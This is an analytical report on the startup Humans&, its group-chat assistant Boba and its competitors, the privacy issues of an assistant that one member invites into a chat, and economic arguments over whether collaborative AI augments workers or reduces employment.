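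The planned launch date comes from SiliconANGLE's January report, which cited the New York Times. Boba missed that date by about half a year and met only the looser one in Trend Hunter's February article.

The bigger change was from a workplace platform to a consumer assistant. AI CERTs reported in April, in an item reposted by Simplify, that Humans& was holding closed trials with mid-sized firms. The item still gave early 2026 as the launch date, so it may have been repeating old information. If the trials took place, the company was working on a business product in the spring but released something else first.

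Starting with consumers makes sense for a small company. A group of friends can try an assistant right away, while a large employer may spend months checking its security. But friends don't pay much. Tidy charges $10 a month, and one subscription covers everyone in the chat. If Boba charged the same, Humans& would need nearly 27 million paying groups to reach $3.2 billion in annual revenue, roughly what a tenfold return for its seed investors might require.

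Boba also runs errands more often than it mediates in the way Zelikman's logo example describes. Ampersand's training may help Boba mediate when friends disagree, but an assistant could set reminders and book restaurants without that training.

Another company has built something closer to the workplace platform. *Teamily AI messenger for team collaboration* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a business messenger in which people and AI agents share group chats, and conversations can turn into documents and slides. Humans& could still build such a platform with Ampersand, as could any developer who uses the model.

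### Other assistants in group chats

Boba entered a crowded market. The table lists some of its competitors by the date they opened or the earliest date they are known to have been available.

| Assistant | Date | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| text.ai | By June 2025 | SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram |
| Continua | Summer 2025 | Existing group chats |
| ChatGPT group chats | November 2025 | ChatGPT's app and website |
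| Tidy for Group Chats | April 2026 | iMessage |
| Convos | By August 2026 | Its own messaging app |
| Wabi | 19 October 2026 | Its own app |
| Grok Team Bots | By 22 October 2026 | xAI's app and Slack |
| Boba | 22 October 2026 | Direct texts and group chats |
| OpenAI's Dot | 28 October 2026 | iMessage and RCS |

Text.ai had most of the same idea more than a year earlier. People added Text.ai's phone number to a conversation and asked for reminders, scheduling and restaurant recommendations (TBPN Digest, 2025). Tidy also makes reservations and browses the web. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that Wabi, which opened to the public three days before Boba, can help plan a trip and make a calendar or tracker inside the chat. Wabi was free at launch.

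OpenAI has tried both group chats and text messaging. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) describes a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan that let people add up to 20 users to a conversation with ChatGPT. Friends had to move their conversation to ChatGPT's own app or website. Dot, an agent for people who pay for ChatGPT Pro, now works by text message. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent* that it can take on tasks and send updates without being asked, which makes it a close competitor to Boba in personal chats.

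The other large companies have mostly put assistants into groups that already use their software, and these assistants generally answer whoever asks. People have been able to call Meta AI into Messenger and WhatsApp groups since its first trials in 2023. Google's Gemini can summarise conversations in Google Chat, the company's workplace messenger. Anthropic has let Slack users tag Claude in a discussion since October 2025, and Slack relaunched Slackbot as a personal assistant in January 2026.

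Grok Team Bots come closer to what Humans& had in mind for the workplace. According to Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), a whole team shares one xAI agent. The nearest equivalent for friends is Microsoft's Mico, which the company's *What is Mico on GroupMe?* describes as an experimental assistant that joins in without being called, remembers things and adapts to the group.

None of Boba's listed functions is unique, so any advantage must come from how well it behaves in a group. Ampersand's training in when to speak may help. OpenAI also said its assistant would know when to stay quiet, but this is difficult for general models. *Text.ai Open-Sources the First Social AI Benchmark to Measure Multiplayer Intelligence* reports a test of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on more than 1,200 group chats. The best model passed about two-thirds of them.

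The chats contain about 13 labelled turns on average. If a model has to get every turn right to pass, a pass rate of two-thirds means it gets about 97 per cent of turns right. At that rate, it would make about two mistakes a day in a chat with 60 daily messages. Text.ai wrote the test and sells a competing assistant, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is hard. But it published the data, and Humans& could use them to compare Ampersand with general models without relying on Persimmon.

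Demand is uncertain too. Axios noted in 2025 that most people still preferred to talk to AI alone. On its launch day, Tidy's group version ranked 14th on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. Neither fact suggests much unmet demand, but neither shows that people dislike assistants in groups, since most had never tried a good one.

An assistant that joins other companies' chat apps also depends on those companies. P.W. (2026), in *An AI Bot for Your RCS Group Chat*, found that Google Messages groups offer no way to add a bot, so he had the bot send its replies from his own phone number, with a robot symbol in front. A messaging company can also withdraw access it has already given. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left WhatsApp in January 2026 after Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from its interface for businesses, a ban that regulators in several countries challenged.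 In January Humans& wanted to own the software people collaborate in, which would have avoided this risk.

### Privacy when one person invites the assistant

When Ana adds Boba to the chat, she decides for four other people. Boba may read everyone's messages, and Humans& may use them to improve it. If Ben didn't want to use an AI assistant, he would have to leave the group or persuade Ana to remove Boba.

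ChatGPT's group chats avoid some of this because each person has to join and set up a profile. That makes it harder to get five friends to use the assistant, but it also means all five have chosen to. Boba is convenient partly because one person can act for the group.

An assistant can stay silent and still read everything. Tidy responds only when someone mentions it, but it has access to the messages in between. On GroupMe, Microsoft offers Copilot, which sees only the messages people send to it, and Mico, which follows the group's conversation. Copilot is better for privacy, but it couldn't warn the friends that they had booked a house for the wrong weekend unless someone asked. A model like Ampersand has to read each message to decide whether to speak, so limiting what Boba reads would remove much of its supposed advantage.

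Boba's approval step doesn't help with this, because it controls what the assistant books, not what it reads. Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. *Convos Wants to Be the First Messaging App* (Ngugi, 2026) describes an app that combines encrypted messages with AI agents in group chats. Encryption can stop an outsider from reading messages as they travel between phones, but an assistant in the conversation needs a readable copy, so the members have to trust whoever runs it.

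Meta is reportedly developing an assistant called Kai that would read group chats less visibly. According to Social Media Today, it would analyse a group's discussion and answer one member in a private sidebar. This would keep needless summaries out of the chat, but the other members might not know that someone had asked an AI about them.

Using messages for training also raises a problem because most notices address the person using the service. Meta (2025), for example, warns people who message a business that it may use their messages to improve its AI, and it labels AI-written replies. The customer is the only private individual in that conversation, but if Ana accepts similar terms when she sets up a group assistant, her friends may never see them.

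This has already led to a lawsuit over a different kind of assistant. In August 2025, a Californian without an Otter.ai account sued the transcription company, alleging that its software, invited by someone else, had recorded him in a meeting and that the company had used the recording for training. Friends in a chat can usually see that an assistant has joined, which is more warning than he says he had, but they can't tell from the member list whether Humans& will keep their messages.

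Boba should introduce itself to everyone in a chat and explain what it reads. Any member should be able to pause it or delete their own messages from its memory. The messaging service can also provide some protection. In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced a setting that lets a group stop its members from exporting the chat or using its messages for AI features.

The fairest rule for training would be to use a group's messages only if everyone agrees, but this would leave Humans& with much less data. If five friends each independently have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about 17 per cent of the time. The company could instead keep only the messages of those who agree, but these can reveal what the others wrote. If Ana's reply to Ben is "sorry to hear about your job", removing Ben's message does little to protect his privacy.

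## The claim that AI should augment workers, and how it was received

Humans& built its models on an argument about work. In January 2026 the founders said AI should augment people, which means raising what a worker can do, and should not automate their jobs, which means doing the work in their place. They made the case in scattered interviews and posts, and it comes down to four steps:

1. The leading laboratories train AI to work alone.
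2. AI that works alone competes with workers.
3. AI trained to collaborate would complement workers.
4. A laboratory that wants AI to be good for people should therefore train it to collaborate.

The founders stressed different things. Peng, who disliked Anthropic's pride in long unattended runs, told the New York Times that she thought of "machines and humans as complementary". Zelikman told the same newspaper, in remarks Landymore quotes, that AI could "allow people to do more together" but that the current question-and-answer format would not achieve this. Goodman used the phrase "humanist AI". Only Peng's remark is about whether people compete with machines. AI that helps people do more together could still reduce hiring, for example if five colleagues with an assistant got enough done that their employer had no reason to hire a sixth.

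### What the leading laboratories train for

The laboratories' stated ambitions support Peng's description of them. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) quotes this definition and blames such ambitions on a wider ideology in computer science, whose highest goal is machines that exceed every human ability. In *On joining humans&*, Taylor Sorensen, the early Humans& employee, similarly expects the current direction of research to produce AI that does longer and longer tasks without human supervision.

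These ambitions don't determine how customers will use a model. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) argues that AI can either automate a task or collaborate on it, depending on how developers design the application and how people choose to use it. An engineer can let a coding agent run unattended for 30 hours or check its work every hour. Anthropic and Google also sell collaborative office tools, so they don't train models only to work autonomously.

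The same essay gives Humans& some support. It warns that a tool that fails to automate a task gets in the expert's way instead of becoming a good collaborator. If an agent drafts a 40-page contract with one bad clause, the lawyer has to search for the mistake without having taken part in the reasoning behind it. A tool designed for collaboration might have asked her about that clause before drafting it. On this view, training for autonomy is unlikely to produce good collaboration as a by-product.

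Sorensen also limits the company's claim by accepting that unsupervised AI may work well, and may even be desirable, for tasks people can specify perfectly. He objects to using it for projects in which people find out what they want as they go, and he thinks people get great meaning from having control over their lives. Those would be reasons to prefer collaboration even if autonomous AI never put anyone out of work, but they don't show that collaboration protects wages.

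### When automation hurts workers

Acemoglu and colleagues, economists at MIT, use the scarcity of expertise to explain the harm to workers. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000, mainly because almost any adult can learn the guard's job in three days, while the controller needs years of training.

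Automation therefore hurts most when it makes scarce expertise cheap. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI with a long strike in 2023 because it threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century as factories replaced their workshops. In American manufacturing, workers' share of value added fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016, a decline that the economists link to automation.

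The same history shows why automation has not made workers unnecessary. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had job specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the people who lost work often did not get the new jobs. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that required more education.

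AI that works alone can thus seriously harm the people whose expertise it reproduces, even if the workforce as a whole eventually recovers. This claim is narrower than the founders', but the harm is enough to justify looking for an alternative.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, because a collaborator doesn't have to be nearly flawless, as an automation tool does. A stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis without being right every time. This argument works for unreliable models but weakens as models improve. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 61 per cent chance of completing a 50-step job without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent the chance is 95 per cent, and an employer might well stop paying someone to supervise it. Sorensen's argument is less affected by this, since even a flawless agent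 can't carry out a decision that its user hasn't made yet.

### Five kinds of technology

The founders' argument is weakest where it infers that collaboration will lead to better jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues divide technologies into five kinds by their effect on the value of workers' skills, and consider only one unambiguously good for workers.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on workers |
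|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain, because output rises but prices may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A better model of the electric stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables by itself | Makes the installers' expertise less valuable |
| Expertise-levelling | A finger clip lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Helps the less expert and exposes the experts to competition |
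| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan and maintain them | Raises demand for new expertise |

A tool can therefore augment workers, in the ordinary sense of making them more productive, without raising their pay. The economists illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024.

One tool watches through a camera on the worker's helmet and gives instructions that an untrained person can follow. Airlines might hire more mechanics, but they would have no reason to pay for skills the job no longer requires. Another tool suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, does the paperwork and generates practice cases. It makes mechanics better at their jobs, but it also lets novices take on work that used to go to veterans. The last tool teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which very few people are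 qualified to do. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only this tool an unequivocal gain for workers, and they admit that such tools may be rare.

All three tools would talk to the worker throughout the job, and all could ask good questions, remember last week's repair and stay quiet when appropriate. Training a model to do these things well, as Humans& does, would equally improve the tool that makes the mechanic's skill less valuable and the one that extends it.

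The company's own systems can augment some workers while automating the work of others. In Zelikman's example of choosing a logo, software collects everyone's views and proposes compromises. This saves the designers a tedious meeting, but it automates the work of an office coordinator whose job is to chase colleagues and keep track of what they decided. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) gives the older example of the alarm clock, which was useful to everyone else but did the work of the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake people for their shifts.

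Ampersand Tutor is harder for the company to present as augmenting workers, because it teaches the pupil directly. The classroom tool that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend leaves the teaching to the teacher. It uses pupils' answers to short quizzes to identify what each one finds difficult, then suggests groups and lesson plans, which the teacher can ignore. Ampersand Tutor competes with human tutors where a school would otherwise have hired one, though it doesn't replace anyone when a family could never have afforded a tutor.

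How an employer uses a tool can matter more than its design. Cleaners at a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest use an assistant called Empowerment Companion, which explains how to remove stubborn stains and uses a camera to check that the work meets the contract. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through an app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two technologies are not very different. They think the cleaners' assistant could be good for workers because its makers want to support the cleaners' independence, but they concede that employers may decide it would be more profitable to use it for surveillance.

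Ampersand could be used either way. It reads every message in a group along with the sender's name, so it could remind a team of a forgotten deadline or show a manager which members reply slowly. Humans& also tests the model by counting how many of their goals its users achieve. A model that scores well on that test will help a manager whose goal is to do the work of ten people with seven.

### How a useful tool can reduce employment

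Even a tool that nobody uses for surveillance can leave fewer people in work. A design agency has 100 employees who each finish 10 projects a year, or 1,000 in all. An assistant raises this to 12.5 projects each, an increase of 25 per cent. The agency lowers its prices, and clients order 10 per cent more work. It now needs

1,100 ÷ 12.5 = 88 employees

Employment has fallen by 12 per cent, even though every remaining designer is more productive and the assistant can't finish a project alone. The agency could keep all 100 people by cutting everyone's hours by 12 per cent, but then most of them would earn less.

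If output per worker rises by a fraction *p* and demand by a fraction *d*, the change in employment is (1 + *d*) ÷ (1 + *p*) − 1. Employment holds steady only if demand grows as fast as output per worker, which in the example means by 25 per cent. If wages were the agency's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by 20 per cent, and clients might conceivably order 25 per cent more. If wages were half its costs, its prices would fall by only 10 per cent, but demand would still have to rise by 25 per cent.

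This problem applies to models trained for collaboration. CollabLLM's training cut people's writing time by 10.4 per cent, so a full-time writer could produce nearly 12 per cent more documents in the same hours. Unless clients wanted that many more documents, they would need fewer writers. People also liked the assistant better, but they could still lose their jobs.

The same question applies to a tool that Acemoglu and colleagues praise. Schneider Electric, which supplies and maintains electrical equipment, has an assistant that helps engineers diagnose faults and draft maintenance reports. It reportedly halved the time that reports take. If reports used to fill a fifth of an engineer's week, each engineer could do about 11 per cent more work. The economists expect demand for engineers to rise because the tool also lets them take on harder jobs, but they have no data on wages, so their classification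 of the tool as good for workers is a forecast.

But demand sometimes grows much faster than output per worker. Many families want a tutor or a lawyer but can't afford one, and a large fall in price could let them hire one. Employment may then rise, but pay can still fall relative to other jobs. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 to 780,000, largely because apps such as Uber removed the need to know the streets or own a licence for the cab. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for the whole economy over the same period. Millions of people chose the work, so they evidently preferred it to their alternatives, but those who had been driving before were worse off.

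Humans& would have a stronger case if its models created work that required new and scarce expertise. An assistant like Boba is unlikely to create such work for its users, because anyone can learn to text it in a minute. It could do so indirectly, by helping groups coordinate well enough to attempt projects that nobody would have started otherwise. Twelve specialists in different countries might design a cheap water pump together if arranging the work no longer took more time than doing it. Zelikman seems to hope for something close to this when he talks about people doing more together, and the January argument would have been clearer if the founders had started with that idea.

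### Praise from investors and doubt from the press

Investors liked the argument as a view of human nature. Felicis wrote that people are "the social species", and that the tools that changed the world most expanded people's ability to live and work together, such as the printing press, aeroplanes and social media. The printing press is a good precedent, though it also put scribes out of work. Social media is an odd example, because Sorensen cites it as the failure that Humans& should avoid.

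Felicis and Scale Venture Partners both own shares in the company. Scale evidently saw no conflict between Zelikman's work on Grok 4 as an agent and a company meant to be an alternative to autonomous AI. The two don't necessarily conflict, since an assistant that follows a project for months needs many of the same abilities as an autonomous agent. But Scale's view suggests that both investors were backing technical skill that the founders could use to build either one.

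Reporters were less impressed. TechCrunch left open whether the talk of empowering people was "just marketing speak", and thought the plan to train a model for social intelligence was more novel than the slogan. It also saw a practical opportunity, because companies were moving from chatbots to agents and the models were good enough, but few employers had worked out how to fit them into a team.

Landymore's article in Futurism mocks Humans& throughout, starting with the headline. Much of it judges the company by its founders' former employers, Anthropic and xAI, and its investors, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, which is weak evidence about what the founders want. The article makes a better point when it says that technology companies seldom announce plans to displace workers and prefer to talk about "boosting productivity". Landymore thinks the large companies' conduct had created a market for a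 more humane message, which entrepreneurs might offer sincerely or cynically. Their sincerity would not change the design agency's calculation.

There was an audience for this message. In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 52 per cent of American workers were worried about what AI would do to their jobs. Workers who already used AI at work were more likely to think it would reduce their opportunities than those who didn't, by 42 per cent to 30 per cent.

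Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has long argued for human-centred AI, was more sympathetic. He told the New York Times that designers were starting to favour such approaches, and that they went back to the principle of "ensuring human control". Human control is valuable, but it does not guarantee employment, since one dispatcher can fully control software that does the work of nine former colleagues.

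### A promise that most companies make

Humans& was also far from the first company to say it would augment people. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, opens with a reporter recalling that executives told him for years they were "augmenting" workers, not automating them, which he treats as a polite lie. The article is about Mechanize, a start-up whose founders openly say they expect to automate most white-collar jobs.

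The larger laboratories describe their missions in much the same language as Humans&. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says it is building "humanist superintelligence", which would amplify human potential rather than replace it. Goodman also used the word "humanist" for Humans&. Tom Gruber's *Humanistic AI* describes two philosophies, one of machines that compete with people and one of machines that augment them, and places his career in the second.

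Guest goes further and argues that all AI is human-centred, because AI is a relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of people's mental work. An abacus and a camera fit this description, as does a sweatshop, which Guest compares with a tailor. If the label "human-centred" also covers a sweatshop, it doesn't protect workers, and it is more useful to ask which people a system helps and whose work it takes over.

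The company's best answer is that it trains its models differently. Humans& built a simulator to score what happens to a group over months, whereas Microsoft can call its AI humanist without changing how it scores a reply. Other developers could test whether this difference makes a better assistant. It doesn't answer the criticism about jobs, because none of the scores Humans& has reported for its models measures whether people stay employed.

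Other supporters of coordination software expect it to change jobs. According to TechCrunch, Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, argued in the week of the launch that companies were wasting AI on isolated pilot projects and should use it to improve how teams share knowledge and run meetings. He added that the people closest to the work would discover what should be "automated, compressed, or totally redesigned". An assistant that follows every conversation in an office would also be very good at identifying work to automate or redesign.

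### What holds the company to its aim

TechCrunch raised the possibility that a big AI company would buy Humans&. The company replied that it had already turned away interested parties and did not want to be acquired. The founders hoped to change how people interact with AI, and Zelikman said they trusted themselves to do it.

Staying independent protects the aim of augmenting workers, because a buyer could immediately move the team to autonomous agents. But the reply is a statement of intent that the founders can revise, as the company revised its plans for Persimmon.

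The founders are probably free to keep their word. New investors bought about 10.7 per cent of the company in the seed round, so they can't outvote the existing shareholders unless their shares carry unusual voting rights. That could change as Humans& raises more money, and TechCrunch expects it to need a lot. If it sold 20 per cent of the company in each of three later rounds, those shareholders' stake would fall from 89.3 per cent to about 46 per cent.

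Commercial pressure could have the same effect without any change of ownership. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in AI that makes workers more valuable, because they see higher returns in automating expertise. An office manager buying software can estimate the savings from cutting three jobs much more easily than the value of better judgement among the remaining staff. If customers want Humans& to help them cut jobs, it will have to turn down revenue to keep to what it said in January.

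A commitment that outsiders could check would be stronger. Humans& could use its contracts to forbid customers from ranking or disciplining individual employees with Ampersand, which would address the difference between the cleaners' assistant and Amazon's app. It could also publish how staff numbers and pay change at companies that adopt its models, including those where they fall.

To find out whether the models make people more capable, the company could use the method of the Turkish school trial and test employees without the assistant after they have used it for six months. Employees who had learned from the assistant would do better than they did before they had it, while those who had come to depend on it might do worse.
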